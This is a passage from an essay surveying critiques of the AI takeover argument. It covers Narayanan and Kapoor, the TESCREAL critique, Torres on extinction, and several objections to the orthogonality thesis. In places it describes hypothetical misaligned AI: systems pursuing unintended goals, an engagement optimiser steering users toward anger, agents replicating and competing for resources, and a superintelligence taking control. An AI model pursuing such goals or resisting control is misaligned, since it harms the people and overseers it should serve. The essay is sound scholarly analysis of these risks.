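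The statement also includes the prediction that AI systems won't be able to work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. This soon looked doubtful. In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors criticised the claim, noting that the "single prompt" was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the records of the run. But they accepted that it added to the mounting evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks with little or no help. According to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan has also said he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026.

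### Resilience and speculative risks

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They don't think observation could settle the risk of nuclear war in the same way.

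Alexander doubts the distinction, since forecasters' estimates of the risk of nuclear war differ by as much as a factor of ten, and he recalls that some people in early 2020 thought a pandemic too speculative to prepare for. Even if the distinction holds, a speculative risk may still be large. A 2% chance of an asteroid strike was a good reason to keep measuring, but it is much less clear what measurement would settle the question about AI before somebody builds the system.

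Narayanan and Kapoor, like Dupuy, refuse to base policy on the probability of something that has never happened. Dupuy regards the catastrophe as fixed, whereas they look for policies that will help whether or not the danger is real. Their approach, *resilience*, means preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the damage. It includes early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and a duty to report incidents. They oppose *nonproliferation*, the policy of confining powerful AI to a few approved developers, because it concentrates power and fails badly if one of those developers makes a mistake. They admit that their own approach could do harm if they are wrong, since releasing models openly would help many people defend themselves but could make a superintelligence harder to control.

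They developed this argument in May 2026 in their reply to Thompson, who thinks the dangers of AI justify "extraordinary" government action. Nonproliferation worked to some extent for nuclear weapons because they need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and rival states can match the leading systems within months. This is a serious objection to any ban that only some countries would obey, but it is not evidence that takeover is unlikely, because a danger can be real even if it is very hard to prevent.

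Like Stiegler's method of trial and repair, resilience works only if society survives the first shock well enough to learn from it.

### A tool, or something that changes its user

Like Alombert, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with the machines of the Industrial Revolution and refuse to treat it as an agent that decides its own future. They think that if AI is normal, the most important risks are harms such as inequality, concentrated power and the pollution of public information, which arise when people and organisations use AI for their own ends. Unlike Alombert, they also give reasons to think misaligned systems would fail to gain power. These reasons may not be sufficient, but they are the kind that could lower Carlsmith's estimate.

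Narayanan and Kapoor also differ from Alombert on policy. In the joint statement, they call the spread of AI through the economy generally good, provided nobody forces it into everything as fast as possible. Alombert wants society to decide what to automate before companies sell the tools to do it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's account of human ability in "AI as Normal Technology" is surprisingly close to Stiegler's. He says that human intelligence has always been artificial, and they say that people are powerful because of their tools, not their biology. They conclude that AI is one more tool, which "we can and should remain in control of". Stiegler thinks nothing is merely a tool, because a tool changes the person who uses it and may take over the knowledge that person needs to judge it.

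Loss of skill is a difficulty for the argument from control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results. A lawyer can check an AI's draft because she has written hundreds herself, but a successor who has only supervised the AI may not notice its mistakes. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had a similar problem, since their sense that a conversation partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

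Controls that depend on human judgement could therefore weaken over the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take, even if nobody relaxed the rules. Firms and schools could prevent this by making people learn the work before they supervise it, as the French navy does with its sailing ship. But that takes time and money, which most firms adopt AI to save.

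## Critiques of the ideology behind superintelligence

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the fear of takeover with predictions about firms, forecasts and safety controls. Other critics ask where the fear came from and why so many people want to build general AI. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres gave the best-known answer in *The TESCREAL bundle* (First Monday, April 2024). They argue that the race to build artificial general intelligence grew out of seven overlapping ideologies descended from eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Torres once held one of these ideologies, longtermism, before deciding it was harmful.

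### Seven ideologies and their ancestry

The acronym combines the initials of the seven. The definitions below follow Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an Asterisk essay that criticises the term.

| Ideology | What its followers believe or do |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to go far beyond their present abilities and lifespans |
| Extropianism | We should settle space and create, or become, many kinds of "posthuman" minds |
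| Singularitarianism | People will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon |
| Cosmism | Much the same as extropianism |
| Rationalism | A community, founded by Yudkowsky, that tries to reason and decide better |
| Effective altruism | A community that uses evidence and reason to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | The effects of our actions on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

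Eugenics and transhumanism are connected through Julian Huxley, an evolutionary biologist who supported eugenics and popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, distinguishes two waves of eugenics. First-wave eugenicists, in the early twentieth century, wanted to improve the human stock over generations by deciding who should breed, while second-wave eugenicists hoped to do it faster with biotechnology. Gebru and Torres argue that transhumanists adopted this ambition and came to see general AI as the way to reach their utopia. *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry by Torres, dates the transhumanist movement to the early 1990s and adds an older root in nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism. An article from the University of Fribourg argues separately that transhumanism is "just eugenics in a new guise", and discusses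 a 1962 meeting in London where Huxley and other scientists considered what biology might do to humanity.

Gebru and Torres hold that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build general AI, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while their makers talk of "safety" to avoid being held to account.

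The ideologies' ancestry alone doesn't show that the attitudes persist. A critic also needs evidence about the people now building AI and what their systems do. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who did much to create modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, but people don't distrust correlation coefficients for that reason. Gebru and Torres don't accuse every engineer of holding these attitudes. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which explains their paper to general readers, notes that not everyone associated with the ideologies believes all of the views, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to them.

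French critics had already identified transhumanism as the ideology of Silicon Valley. Alombert, for example, sees it behind the open letter of March 2023. Her objection is that every gain in power brings a loss, which doesn't depend on transhumanism's historical link to eugenics through Julian Huxley. Gebru and Torres worry more about who gets to decide which people are superior. Their practical advice is nearly the same as hers, since the small models for particular tasks that Alombert recommends are close to what Gebru and Torres call well-scoped systems.

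### Why nobody can test a general system

A system is well-scoped if its makers can say what it is for and in what conditions it should work. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did badly in hospitals, but it had one job, so researchers could count the cases it missed. The abstract of Gebru and Torres's paper, much of which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, contrasts such systems with undefined ones "like 'AGI'", which nobody can properly test for safety. Definitions of general AI exist, but they differ and don't help a tester much. Globaia quotes the one in OpenAI's charter, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A tester would have to cover surgery, banking, police work and thousands of other jobs, in conditions nobody has listed.

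This engineering argument doesn't depend on the history of eugenics, and it is the better part of the paper. But it can be pushed too far, since we license doctors even though no exam covers every patient they will meet. Still, we have long experience of how doctors fail, and one doctor's bad habit doesn't affect a million consultations at once, as a flaw in a general system could. So tests of a general system can teach us a good deal, but they can't give us the kind of assurance that engineers can give about a bridge.

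The argument also supports the people Gebru and Torres criticise. Carlsmith's third premise is that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy, and this is more likely if nobody can test a general system in the range of situations it will face. Gebru and Torres expect the harm to come from careless companies, not from machines with the wrong goals, but a system nobody can properly test might do harm in either way. The two camps also recommend similar policies. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and Yudkowsky wants to pause it indefinitely.

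### What defenders dispute

Brennan accepts part of the case. Yudkowsky thinks that general AI will probably kill us all, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that anyone who delays it will be responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from ours can and should spread to the stars. Similarly, a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats agree on. Naming these assumptions helps outsiders, who may read either man without having heard of transhumanism.

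Brennan objects that Torres writes as if anyone who accepts one of the seven beliefs accepts them all. An effective altruist may find the arguments about AI convincing without wanting to live forever or settle space. Torres also takes offence at thought experiments, such as Yudkowsky's question of whether torturing one person is better than letting an unimaginable number of people get dust specks in their eyes. Brennan replies that moral philosophy is full of repugnant puzzles, and that Torres has found little evidence that anyone has acted on these.

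Brennan's most important claim is that the real disagreement is factual. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. A longtermist who thought climate change was the largest risk might seriously consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for one because they think other threats are larger. Whether people worry about AI or the climate depends on whether they expect AI to be able to kill everyone within thirty years, not on their ethics.

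This is mostly right, but Brennan goes too far in concluding that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Some longtermists estimate that at least 10^58 people, most of them digital, could live in the future. Anyone who takes that number at face value can justify enormous sacrifices for a one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk. Brennan answers that longtermists regard such conclusions as paradoxes to solve, and that people who worry about AI think the danger is likely and near. Their philosophy therefore matters most when the probability of disaster is tiny, and Carlsmith's estimate of 5% is not tiny.

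The comparison of Andreessen and Yudkowsky also limits what the TESCREAL critique can explain. DAIR quotes Torres's remark that effective altruists and "accelerationists", who want AI as fast as possible, have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". But if the same worldview produces both groups, it can't explain why only some of them are afraid. At most it explains why they agree that general AI is possible and coming soon, which concerns Carlsmith's first two premises. The supposed ideology has no single answer to whether such a system would seek power or whether people could stop it.

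### When the origin of a belief counts against it

An estate agent calls every house a bargain, so you learn nothing when he says it about the one you are looking at. It may still be a bargain, and you can find out by checking what the neighbours' houses sold for. After that, his reasons for saying it no longer matter.

The origin of a belief about AI counts against relying on it if people would hold the belief whether or not it was true. It doesn't count against an argument we can check without trusting the person who made it. Philosophers call rejecting such an argument because of its origin the *genetic fallacy*.

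Between these two cases, the origins of a belief matter by degrees. Suppose, to take invented figures, that 90% of a movement's members would come to fear AI if the danger were real, and 80% would even if it weren't. Learning that one member is afraid then multiplies the odds of danger by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so someone who thought the danger 5% likely should move to about 5.6%. If instead 60% of a group of scientists would be afraid if the danger were real and only 20% if it weren't, learning that one of them is afraid triples the odds, and 5% becomes nearly 14%. A second scientist who formed his view by talking to the first adds much less evidence.

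Much of the argument for takeover can be checked without considering who makes it. A reader can judge whether a machine with a goal would have a reason to stay switched on without knowing what Bostrom thinks about immortality. But Carlsmith's 40% for his third premise is a judgement, not the result of a calculation. When an argument depends on a judgement like this, it is fair to ask who is judging and what they were already inclined to think, as Carlsmith does about himself.

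Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are a hard case for the TESCREAL critique. Both made their names by developing neural networks, the technique behind present AI systems, and not in any of the seven movements. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that Hinton said he left Google in 2023 mainly to criticise it freely. A scientist has little to gain by deciding that his life's work may be a catastrophe. Hinton and Bengio may have picked up some of their reasons from Bostrom or Yudkowsky, who are transhumanists, but the ideology can't explain why two specialists who don't share it found those reasons good.

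Hinton and Bengio's opinion isn't decisive. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them for the same work, dismisses the danger, and Swoboda and colleagues observe that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. The sceptics' motives can be questioned too. Swoboda and colleagues list Nick Clegg among those who wanted attention kept on AI's present problems, at a time when he was president of global affairs at Meta, which builds AI and has an interest in playing down the risk that it might kill people. Clegg's motive doesn't make him wrong, any more than Yudkowsky's hopes for the future make Yudkowsky wrong.

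### What Torres thinks about extinction

Torres criticizes this ideology but doesn't dismiss the danger itself. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) describes a scenario in which a superintelligence kills everyone within a week for reasons we could never understand, then uses the atoms in our bodies for its own ends. Torres doesn't endorse the scenario and is "quite skeptical" of the "AI doomer" position, but asks how bad the event would be if it happened, separating the process of dying out from the state of no longer existing.

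| View | Everyone dies violently | Everyone freely stops having children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence: only the manner of dying out matters | Very bad, because of the suffering and the lives cut short | Not bad |
| Further loss: the absence of future people is also bad | Very bad, and for many the lost future is the worst part | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinction: a world without us is better | The dying is very bad, but its result is an improvement | Good |

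Torres holds the equivalence view, with some qualifications. On this view, the trillions of people who would never be born don't count, but the death of more than eight billion people would be "unimaginably terrible", and we may have very strong reasons to do everything we can to prevent it. Torres adds that people who died knowing that everything was ending could feel a kind of despair that ordinary disasters don't cause, since nobody could comfort them with the thought that it isn't the end of the world.

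Someone can therefore reject the whole TESCREAL bundle and still have a reason to care about AI takeover. A 1% chance that a machine will kill eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives, roughly the death toll of the Second World War, without counting future generations.

Torres also points out that some of the disputed philosophy makes extinction look less bad. Bostrom once defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". A superintelligence would fit that description, so humanity in his sense would survive if one replaced us. Other longtermists use "human" for any descendants with comparable moral status, biological or not. Someone who thinks this way might doubt Carlsmith's sixth premise, that the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be a catastrophe. Torres, who finds such a replacement abhorrent, has less reason to doubt it.

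Torres refers readers to other writings on how likely all this is, but makes one argument about it in a footnote on *AI 2027*. Adding details to a story makes it more believable but less probable, because each detail could be false. This is a good reason not to expect events to follow *AI 2027*, but a poor reason to doubt that some takeover will happen, since that general claim would be true if any one of many different stories came true.

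The bioethicist Vilaça (2026) replied in the same journal with *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*. He first complains that Torres claims, without reviewing the literature, that philosophers lack a robust framework for the question, although a Google Scholar search for "artificial superintelligence" and "theoretical framework" gives 259 results. That shows that Torres should have checked, but not that any of the results contains a good framework. Vilaça then accuses Torres of lumping different views together and treating what is true of some transhumanists as true of everyone in the group. Brennan makes the same complaint from the other side of the debate, which makes it more convincing.

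Vilaça's last complaint is that the word "eugenics" makes opponents sound reprehensible "at the origin", before anyone has examined what they argue. He has a personal interest here, because Torres objected in a footnote to the "digital eugenics" that Vilaça and Andrea Lavazza explored in a paper. They had asked what we should do if extinction were imminent and unavoidable, and suggested that leaving behind silicon-based successors that carried some of what we value would be better than doing nothing. Torres had elsewhere defined digital eugenicists as people who want to do away with biology altogether. Vilaça is right that this doesn't describe a paper in which biology is already doomed. The label lets readers avoid asking whether the successors would be worth having, which was the only question he and Lavazza raised.

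He also suspects that Torres is drawn to superintelligence because it is an exotic threat. In an article with Nicholas Agar, Vilaça argues that superintelligence is a "charismatic" danger that draws attention away from others, and that we should divide our "finite pool of worry" according to the evidence. This criticism doesn't apply to Torres, whose article explicitly assumes the scenario for the sake of argument. But researchers can test whether worry is finite, and a much more popular objection depends on that idea.

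### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In June 2023 Gebru described the warnings of catastrophe as a diversion by the same people who had invested heavily in AI companies. An editorial in Nature that year made a similar case, and Human Rights Watch's Frederike Kaltheuner wanted people to focus on known problems such as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues restate the objection as a formal argument, with the premises that talk of extinction has four effects and that these effects distract people from the harm AI does now. They find most of the argument unsupported.

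| Alleged effect | Swoboda and colleagues' reply |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | ChatGPT is a simpler explanation of both the investment and the worry |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Executives dominate debates in other industries too, and usually play risks down, as tobacco companies did |
| Companies steer discussion towards the future | Google took an image generator offline over inaccurate and biased pictures, and OpenAI's staff alleged that it had kept them from reporting risks |
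| Politicians make laws about future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk |

The first reply is the strongest. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, and ChatGPT was enough to attract investors without warnings of catastrophe. The other examples are weaker evidence. The governor, Gavin Newsom, gave the burden on California's AI companies as one reason for his veto, but this doesn't show that he cared more about present harms, and a year later he signed a narrower law on catastrophic risks. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter of March 2023. We should still judge the paper by its argument, as we should Bostrom's work. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there could be some distraction. Someone who worries about bias may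 want to spend money on cleaning training data, which might do nothing to prevent a takeover.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi provide better evidence in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. People were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction to begin with.

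This is good evidence against a finite pool of worry, at least among the public and over the few minutes a survey takes. It can't show what years of such headlines would do. Survey respondents can also say that two things worry them a great deal without giving anything up, whereas a parliament that spends a week on one bill can't spend that week on another, and a foundation can give away each dollar only once. The experiments measured people's concern and leave open what happens to time and money.

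Swoboda and colleagues examine another argument for spending little on preventing an AI takeover, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. It holds that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or gullible, so we need not prepare for superintelligence if we deal with these failings. Canguilhem's point about the decision-makers hidden behind the machine lends the argument some appeal. But we have to know which failings matter most, and that is hard to find out without studying how a takeover might happen. If the argument's defenders count every mistake as human frailty, including a failure to foresee what a machine will do, their claim is true by definition and doesn't help us decide where to spend money.

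### Who gets a hearing

Talk of extinction might still shift power even if it distracts nobody from present harms. A minister who believes that the worst danger from AI is a future system that escapes control will want advice from people who understand the most advanced models, and many of them work for the companies that build them. A man whose benefits were stopped by mistake because of an algorithm knows a great deal about the harm AI does now, but that knowledge won't help the minister with superintelligence. The public could go on worrying about present harms, as Hoes and Gilardi found that it does, while the minister's rules dealt with superintelligence instead.

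Warnings of extinction from AI have reached the European institutions. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a review of the assumptions behind such warnings, reports that in a 2023 speech to the European Parliament the president of the European Commission echoed the Center for AI Safety's statement about the "risk of extinction from AI". In October 2024 Bengio became chair of one of the working groups on the Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

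These facts show influence, but it is less clear that anyone lost by it. Bengio is a university professor who has criticised the companies, and he chaired one working group among several. To show a real shift of power, a critic would have to compare who sat on such bodies, what rules they wrote and what governments spent on enforcement, before and after the warnings became prominent. Even then, the shift would be a fault only if the warnings were exaggerated. If superintelligence may well kill us, officials who consult Bengio are doing their job. The complaint about power therefore can't be used to dismiss the danger, because whether the complaint is justified depends on how serious the danger is.

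The promise of general AI may do more than the fear of it to concentrate power. Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, launched the Stargate data-centre project at the White House in January 2025 by telling President Trump to expect general AI within his term. He said superintelligence would come next and solve problems that people had never imagined solving. *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, published by Tech Policy Press, quotes him while introducing researchers who want their field to stop treating general AI as its guiding aim. A critic can reject Son's pitch without a theory about eugenics or a judgement on whether the machine he promised would be safe.

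## Whether a machine that does not think can be capable and have harmful goals

Whether the machine Son promised would be safe depends partly on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. French critics of AI seldom discuss the thesis by name, but they often say that AI does not think. If a machine had to think to be intelligent or to have a goal, the thesis would not apply to any machine we know how to build.

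### The same result by different means

Alombert supports the claim with Simondon's warning that a person and a calculator can reach the same sum by quite different operations. The warning is sound, but it doesn't count against the thesis, because Bostrom judges intelligence by how well a system predicts and plans. A shop's till, for example, calculates the right change without understanding what money is.

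The philosopher Daniel Andler and the cognitive scientist Mehdi Khamassi, who do not belong to Stiegler's line, distinguish two projects that have both been called AI (Andler and Khamassi 2025, *IA, quo vadis ?*, a chapter for a book due in autumn 2026). The first aims to make intelligence that is synthetic in the chemist's sense, as synthetic vanillin is the same molecule as the vanillin in a vanilla pod. The second aims only for a substitute that does the job, as chicory does for people who can't get coffee. AI's founders hoped for the first, but researchers soon set aside consciousness, understanding and emotion and worked on the second, one task at a time. Simondon's point shows that a good substitute is not a synthesis, but the takeover argument requires only a substitute.

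How a system works does matter when we try to predict what it will do next. Andler and Khamassi describe asking ChatGPT how long thirty shirts take to dry in the sun if five shirts take five hours, and it answered thirty hours. Newer systems avoid many such traps, but the general point still holds. We trust an exam to show what a person can do elsewhere only because we know from long experience that people who can solve very hard problems rarely fail very easy ones. A machine that works differently may have much more uneven abilities. This is a good reason to doubt that high test scores prove general ability, though researchers can reduce the doubt by testing more widely.

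The same caution applies to a machine's apparent values. If a machine can give considerate answers through operations quite unlike a considerate person's, those answers are weak evidence that it will act considerately in a situation nobody has tried. The objection that a chatbot only imitates kindness is therefore a reason to worry about orthogonality, since the imitation may not extend beyond the examples it learned from.

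### Goals that come from tools and shared life

Stiegler's account of tools suggests a better objection, though he never aimed it at Bostrom. People acquire new goals through the tools they use. Nobody wanted to be a novelist before there was writing, and a child who takes up the violin comes to want things she could not have wanted before, such as a cleaner tone on the top string. In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, Stiegler says that knowledge drives human evolution, which now proceeds through artificial organs, and provides its "criteria of selection". By knowledge he means knowing how to work and how to live as well as how to theorise, and each of these includes a shared sense of what is worth keeping. If he is right, Bostrom's picture of intelligence and goals as independent axes is misleading, because anything that becomes more intelligent also changes what it wants.

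This is a plausible account of how people acquire their goals, but a person can still have a skill without the goal that usually develops with it. Medical schools teach the aim of healing along with medical skill, and Harold Shipman, a British family doctor, used that skill to murder more than two hundred of his patients.

Stiegler's own theory of proletarianisation also requires that a capability can be separated from the ends people learned alongside it. A good weaver, for example, knows how to move the shuttle and can tell good cloth from bad. The mechanical loom takes over the movements and will weave whatever its owner sets it to weave.

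A defender of the objection might answer that a machine's goals will come from its training and the uses people make of it, so "almost any goal" is a merely theoretical possibility. That is right, and the better question is which goals a particular history of training is likely to produce. But those goals may not be good. Pharmacological critics, of all people, should not assume that whatever forms through techniques is benign, and when MIRI complains that developers "grow" their systems, its point is that nobody chooses the resulting goals.

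### Understanding without reason

Stiegler describes a machine that analyzes well but cannot judge what the analysis is for. He starts from Kant, who distinguished the understanding, which sorts experience under concepts, from reason, which combines the results into a whole. Kant also thought that a rational being sets its own ends. In Stiegler's version, the "analytical power" of the understanding has passed to algorithms, which exercise it without any experience of the world. Interpretation can't pass to them, because it means choosing between possibilities that a record leaves open, and the record can't settle that choice.

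In Stiegler's account, reason loses to automated analysis because reason is slower. Digital signals travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, some four million times faster than nerve impulses, so the analysis is finished before anyone has deliberated. His example is Alan Greenspan, the former head of the American central bank. On Stiegler's reading, Greenspan defended himself after the financial crisis by arguing that nobody can theorise about an automated financial economy, and concluded that he had no responsibility to act.

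The comparison of speeds is weaker than it looks, because the speed of a signal is a poor guide to how soon a system reaches a decision, and regulators can make a trading system wait. But people often don't, and then Stiegler's description is accurate.

Stiegler does not seem to deny Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that skill in finding means does not bring good ends with it. He argues that the automated understanding has no access to the faculty that would judge ends. Stiegler's position is more pessimistic, since Bostrom allows that a clever machine might happen to have decent goals and might even grasp the moral truth.

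Stiegler could reply that a machine without reason has no goals of its own and serves the ends of the company that runs it. This is often right, but a company might set a system to maximise the time people spend on an app, and the system might find that angry people stay longest. The company wanted money and its users wanted entertainment, yet the system steers towards anger as reliably as if somebody had wanted it. In the sense that matters to the takeover argument, making people angry is a goal of the system that its makers did not intend.

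Stiegler does deny that a system can ever produce new categories, the kind of invention that changes how scientists see their subject, because he thinks such categories come from interpretation. If he is right and a takeover requires inventions like that, a machine with understanding but without reason could not take over. His claim is about the limits of what such machines can do, so it bears on Carlsmith's first premise, and evidence about whether AI can produce anything new is relevant to it.

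### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon use a similar distinction directly against the argument for catastrophe. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), they take the standard argument to have two premises: that AI may become superintelligent and escape our control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are plausible only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

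| Sense of "intelligence" | AI may far surpass us and escape our control | Any level of it can go with any goal |
|---|---|---|
| General: the kind people have, which includes examining one's own goals | Plausible | Doubtful |
| Instrumental: skill at reaching whatever goal one has | Doubtful | Plausible |

The argument is invalid if its premises use "intelligence" in different senses, and one premise is false if they use it in the same sense. Müller and Cannon still accept that instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

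This objection is right about some popular versions of the argument, which assume that a machine could be versatile enough to outwit us yet single-minded in wanting paperclips. The careful versions have two replies. One concerns the bottom left of the table. A system that was much better than we are at research, hacking, persuasion and strategy could defeat us without ever asking whether its goals were worthwhile, just as an army can conquer a country for a stupid reason. Carlsmith lists abilities of this sort, and the only more general ones he requires are planning and an understanding of power.

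The reply about the top right is less decisive. Someone who examines her goals has to judge them by some standard, and that standard comes from other things she cares about. A machine that judged its goal of making paperclips against its other preferences might well keep it. People who have reflected long and honestly have chosen very different lives, including those of monks, revolutionaries and hedge-fund managers. But Müller and Cannon could answer that reflection does change people's goals, sometimes a lot, so a machine capable of it might not keep any fixed goal for long. That would make the paperclip story less likely, but it would also make the machine harder to predict.

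Andler and Khamassi make the same point using examples from robotics. They hold that general intelligence requires autonomy, the capacity to set one's own goals, and they distinguish original autonomy from derived autonomy. An "autonomous" submarine that recovers an object from a wreck chooses its route and movements, but its operator chose the mission. Some robots now choose their intermediate goals too. A robot meant to become unbeatable at chess may decide to recharge its battery and practise handling the pieces before it plays, but it can't decide to give up chess.

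They think engineers will have to allow more of this freedom, and they illustrate why with a maze. Suppose the exit is in the north, but the only route to it starts with a long detour south. If the engineer rewards robots for getting closer to the exit, those that set off south score badly, and selection discards them over many generations. The robots find the way out only if they also earn a bonus for trying routes that no robot has tried. Such curiosity makes a system more capable because it lets the system depart from what its designer thought was progress.

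Andler and Khamassi cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's point that the more autonomy we give a machine, the greater the risk that it will act against human values. For example, a robot told to move an object as fast as possible may throw it and break it. Andler and Khamassi hope that a system combining a language model with a learned model of the physical world would understand our rules well enough to follow them consistently, but they report that present models do not reliably do so.

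They nevertheless consider the fear that AI will subjugate or exterminate us exaggerated, although they expect AI to become *surpuissante*, or overwhelmingly powerful, perhaps within years or decades. They imagine a strange intelligence that never passes through a human stage and gives us correct solutions that we could not have found and cannot explain. Their main argument is that such a system would seem truly dangerous only if it had original autonomy, and that it is hard to say how it could acquire it. They worry more about the few people who control the technology.

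Their own example weakens the reason they give. The robot that throws the object has only derived autonomy, since a person gave it the task, yet it does something its maker did not want. A much more capable system could go wrong in the same way on a much larger scale. Whether it would also resist correction is a separate question, but it can have a bad final goal without choosing that goal freely.

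### The frame problem

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, disputes the thesis in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), arguing that intelligence without the right values would be paralysed. He relies on the *frame problem*, the difficulty of telling which of the countless facts and possible actions in a situation are relevant.

A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns. A program that chose the best first move by examining every possible sequence of moves would have to consider 30^60 of them, or about 4 × 10^88, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. An answer of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take 10^2000 forms. Outside games and texts, there is no limit to what might happen next. An agent that first built a neutral picture of the world and then checked every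 option against its goal would never act.

Living things avoid this because evolution has given them filters. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before it has thought about it. Heylighen concludes that knowledge and values can't be separated in any intelligence that works in the real world. He thinks language models acquire our filters because they learn from human writing which continuations are plausible, and what people find plausible depends on what they value. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly add a word such as "wrong". A model designing a paperclip factory will not propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes this a sensible next step.

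A developer could force such a system to maximise one quantity and ignore everything else. Heylighen answers that this would bring back the frame problem. The system would have to list every obstacle to paperclip production, including termites, meteorites and nesting birds, then work out a remedy for each and the side effects of every remedy. Metal beams, for example, keep out termites but rust. He calls the catastrophe scenarios "astronomically implausible".

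The argument establishes that an intelligent agent needs some way of picking out what matters, but not that it must do this the way humans do. The chess program Stockfish examines a tiny fraction of the possible games because it has a quick method of estimating how good a position is, and that method serves only the aim of winning. What is relevant depends on the goal, so an agent with a peculiar goal would need filters suited to that goal, which is consistent with the orthogonality thesis. Heylighen says that rules of thumb like a chess program's work only for one kind of problem, which is a fair reason to think that a general agent would be hard to build, but not that it would be kind.

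A system would also not need perfect solutions to take control. A property developer faces the same endless list of obstacles, including termites, and still puts up buildings. The system would only have to plan better than the people trying to stop it, who can't examine every possibility either.

Heylighen's paper contains further evidence against his strong conclusion. He thinks developers must train models to refuse requests for help with bombs, blackmail and hacking, but this training would be unnecessary if knowledge came with the right values. He traces wars, coups and poisonings to the drive for dominance that evolution gave us, so the most value-laden intelligence on Earth is also capable of terrible goals. At the end, he concedes that AI agents selected for their ability to copy themselves could evolve values that conflict with ours and compete with us for resources such as electricity.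 He therefore advises against letting agents replicate, a precaution that would be unnecessary if intelligence and harmful goals could not go together.

The remaining claim is about likelihood. Systems that learn from human writing absorb much of human common sense, which is a reason to expect better goals from them than from a mind drawn at random. This bears on Carlsmith's third premise, about how hard safe systems will be to build. If it persuaded us to halve the probability of that premise, his overall risk estimate would also halve, to about 2.6%, which is a real reduction but nowhere near an astronomical one.

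### Do language models only average?

Another common argument concerns capability. Alombert says that language models reproduce what is most probable in past texts and filter out what is original. The mathematician Giuseppe Longo gives the fullest version in *La créativité du vivant face à l'émergence des corrélations*, a chapter in a volume on AI that Alombert co-edited. He holds that the mathematics of these systems "imposes averages" and is therefore the opposite of human invention.

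A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every token that might come next, based on the text so far. In Longo's example, after "Marie's favourite dish is", the word "pizza" gets a higher probability than "wood". During training, engineers show the model an enormous amount of text with the next token hidden, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to make the correct token a little more probable. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

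If the model always picked the most likely token, it would give the same answer every time. Its makers therefore let it choose at random, for instance among the *k* most likely tokens, or among the most likely ones whose probabilities together pass a set limit. Longo thinks they do this to make people believe the machine is creative. He compares the results to hurricanes, whose shapes are always new but never creative. By contrast, he thinks that when a jazz singer tries an unfamiliar variation on a standard, the risk she takes in front of her audience, and the emotion that goes with it, structure what she invents.

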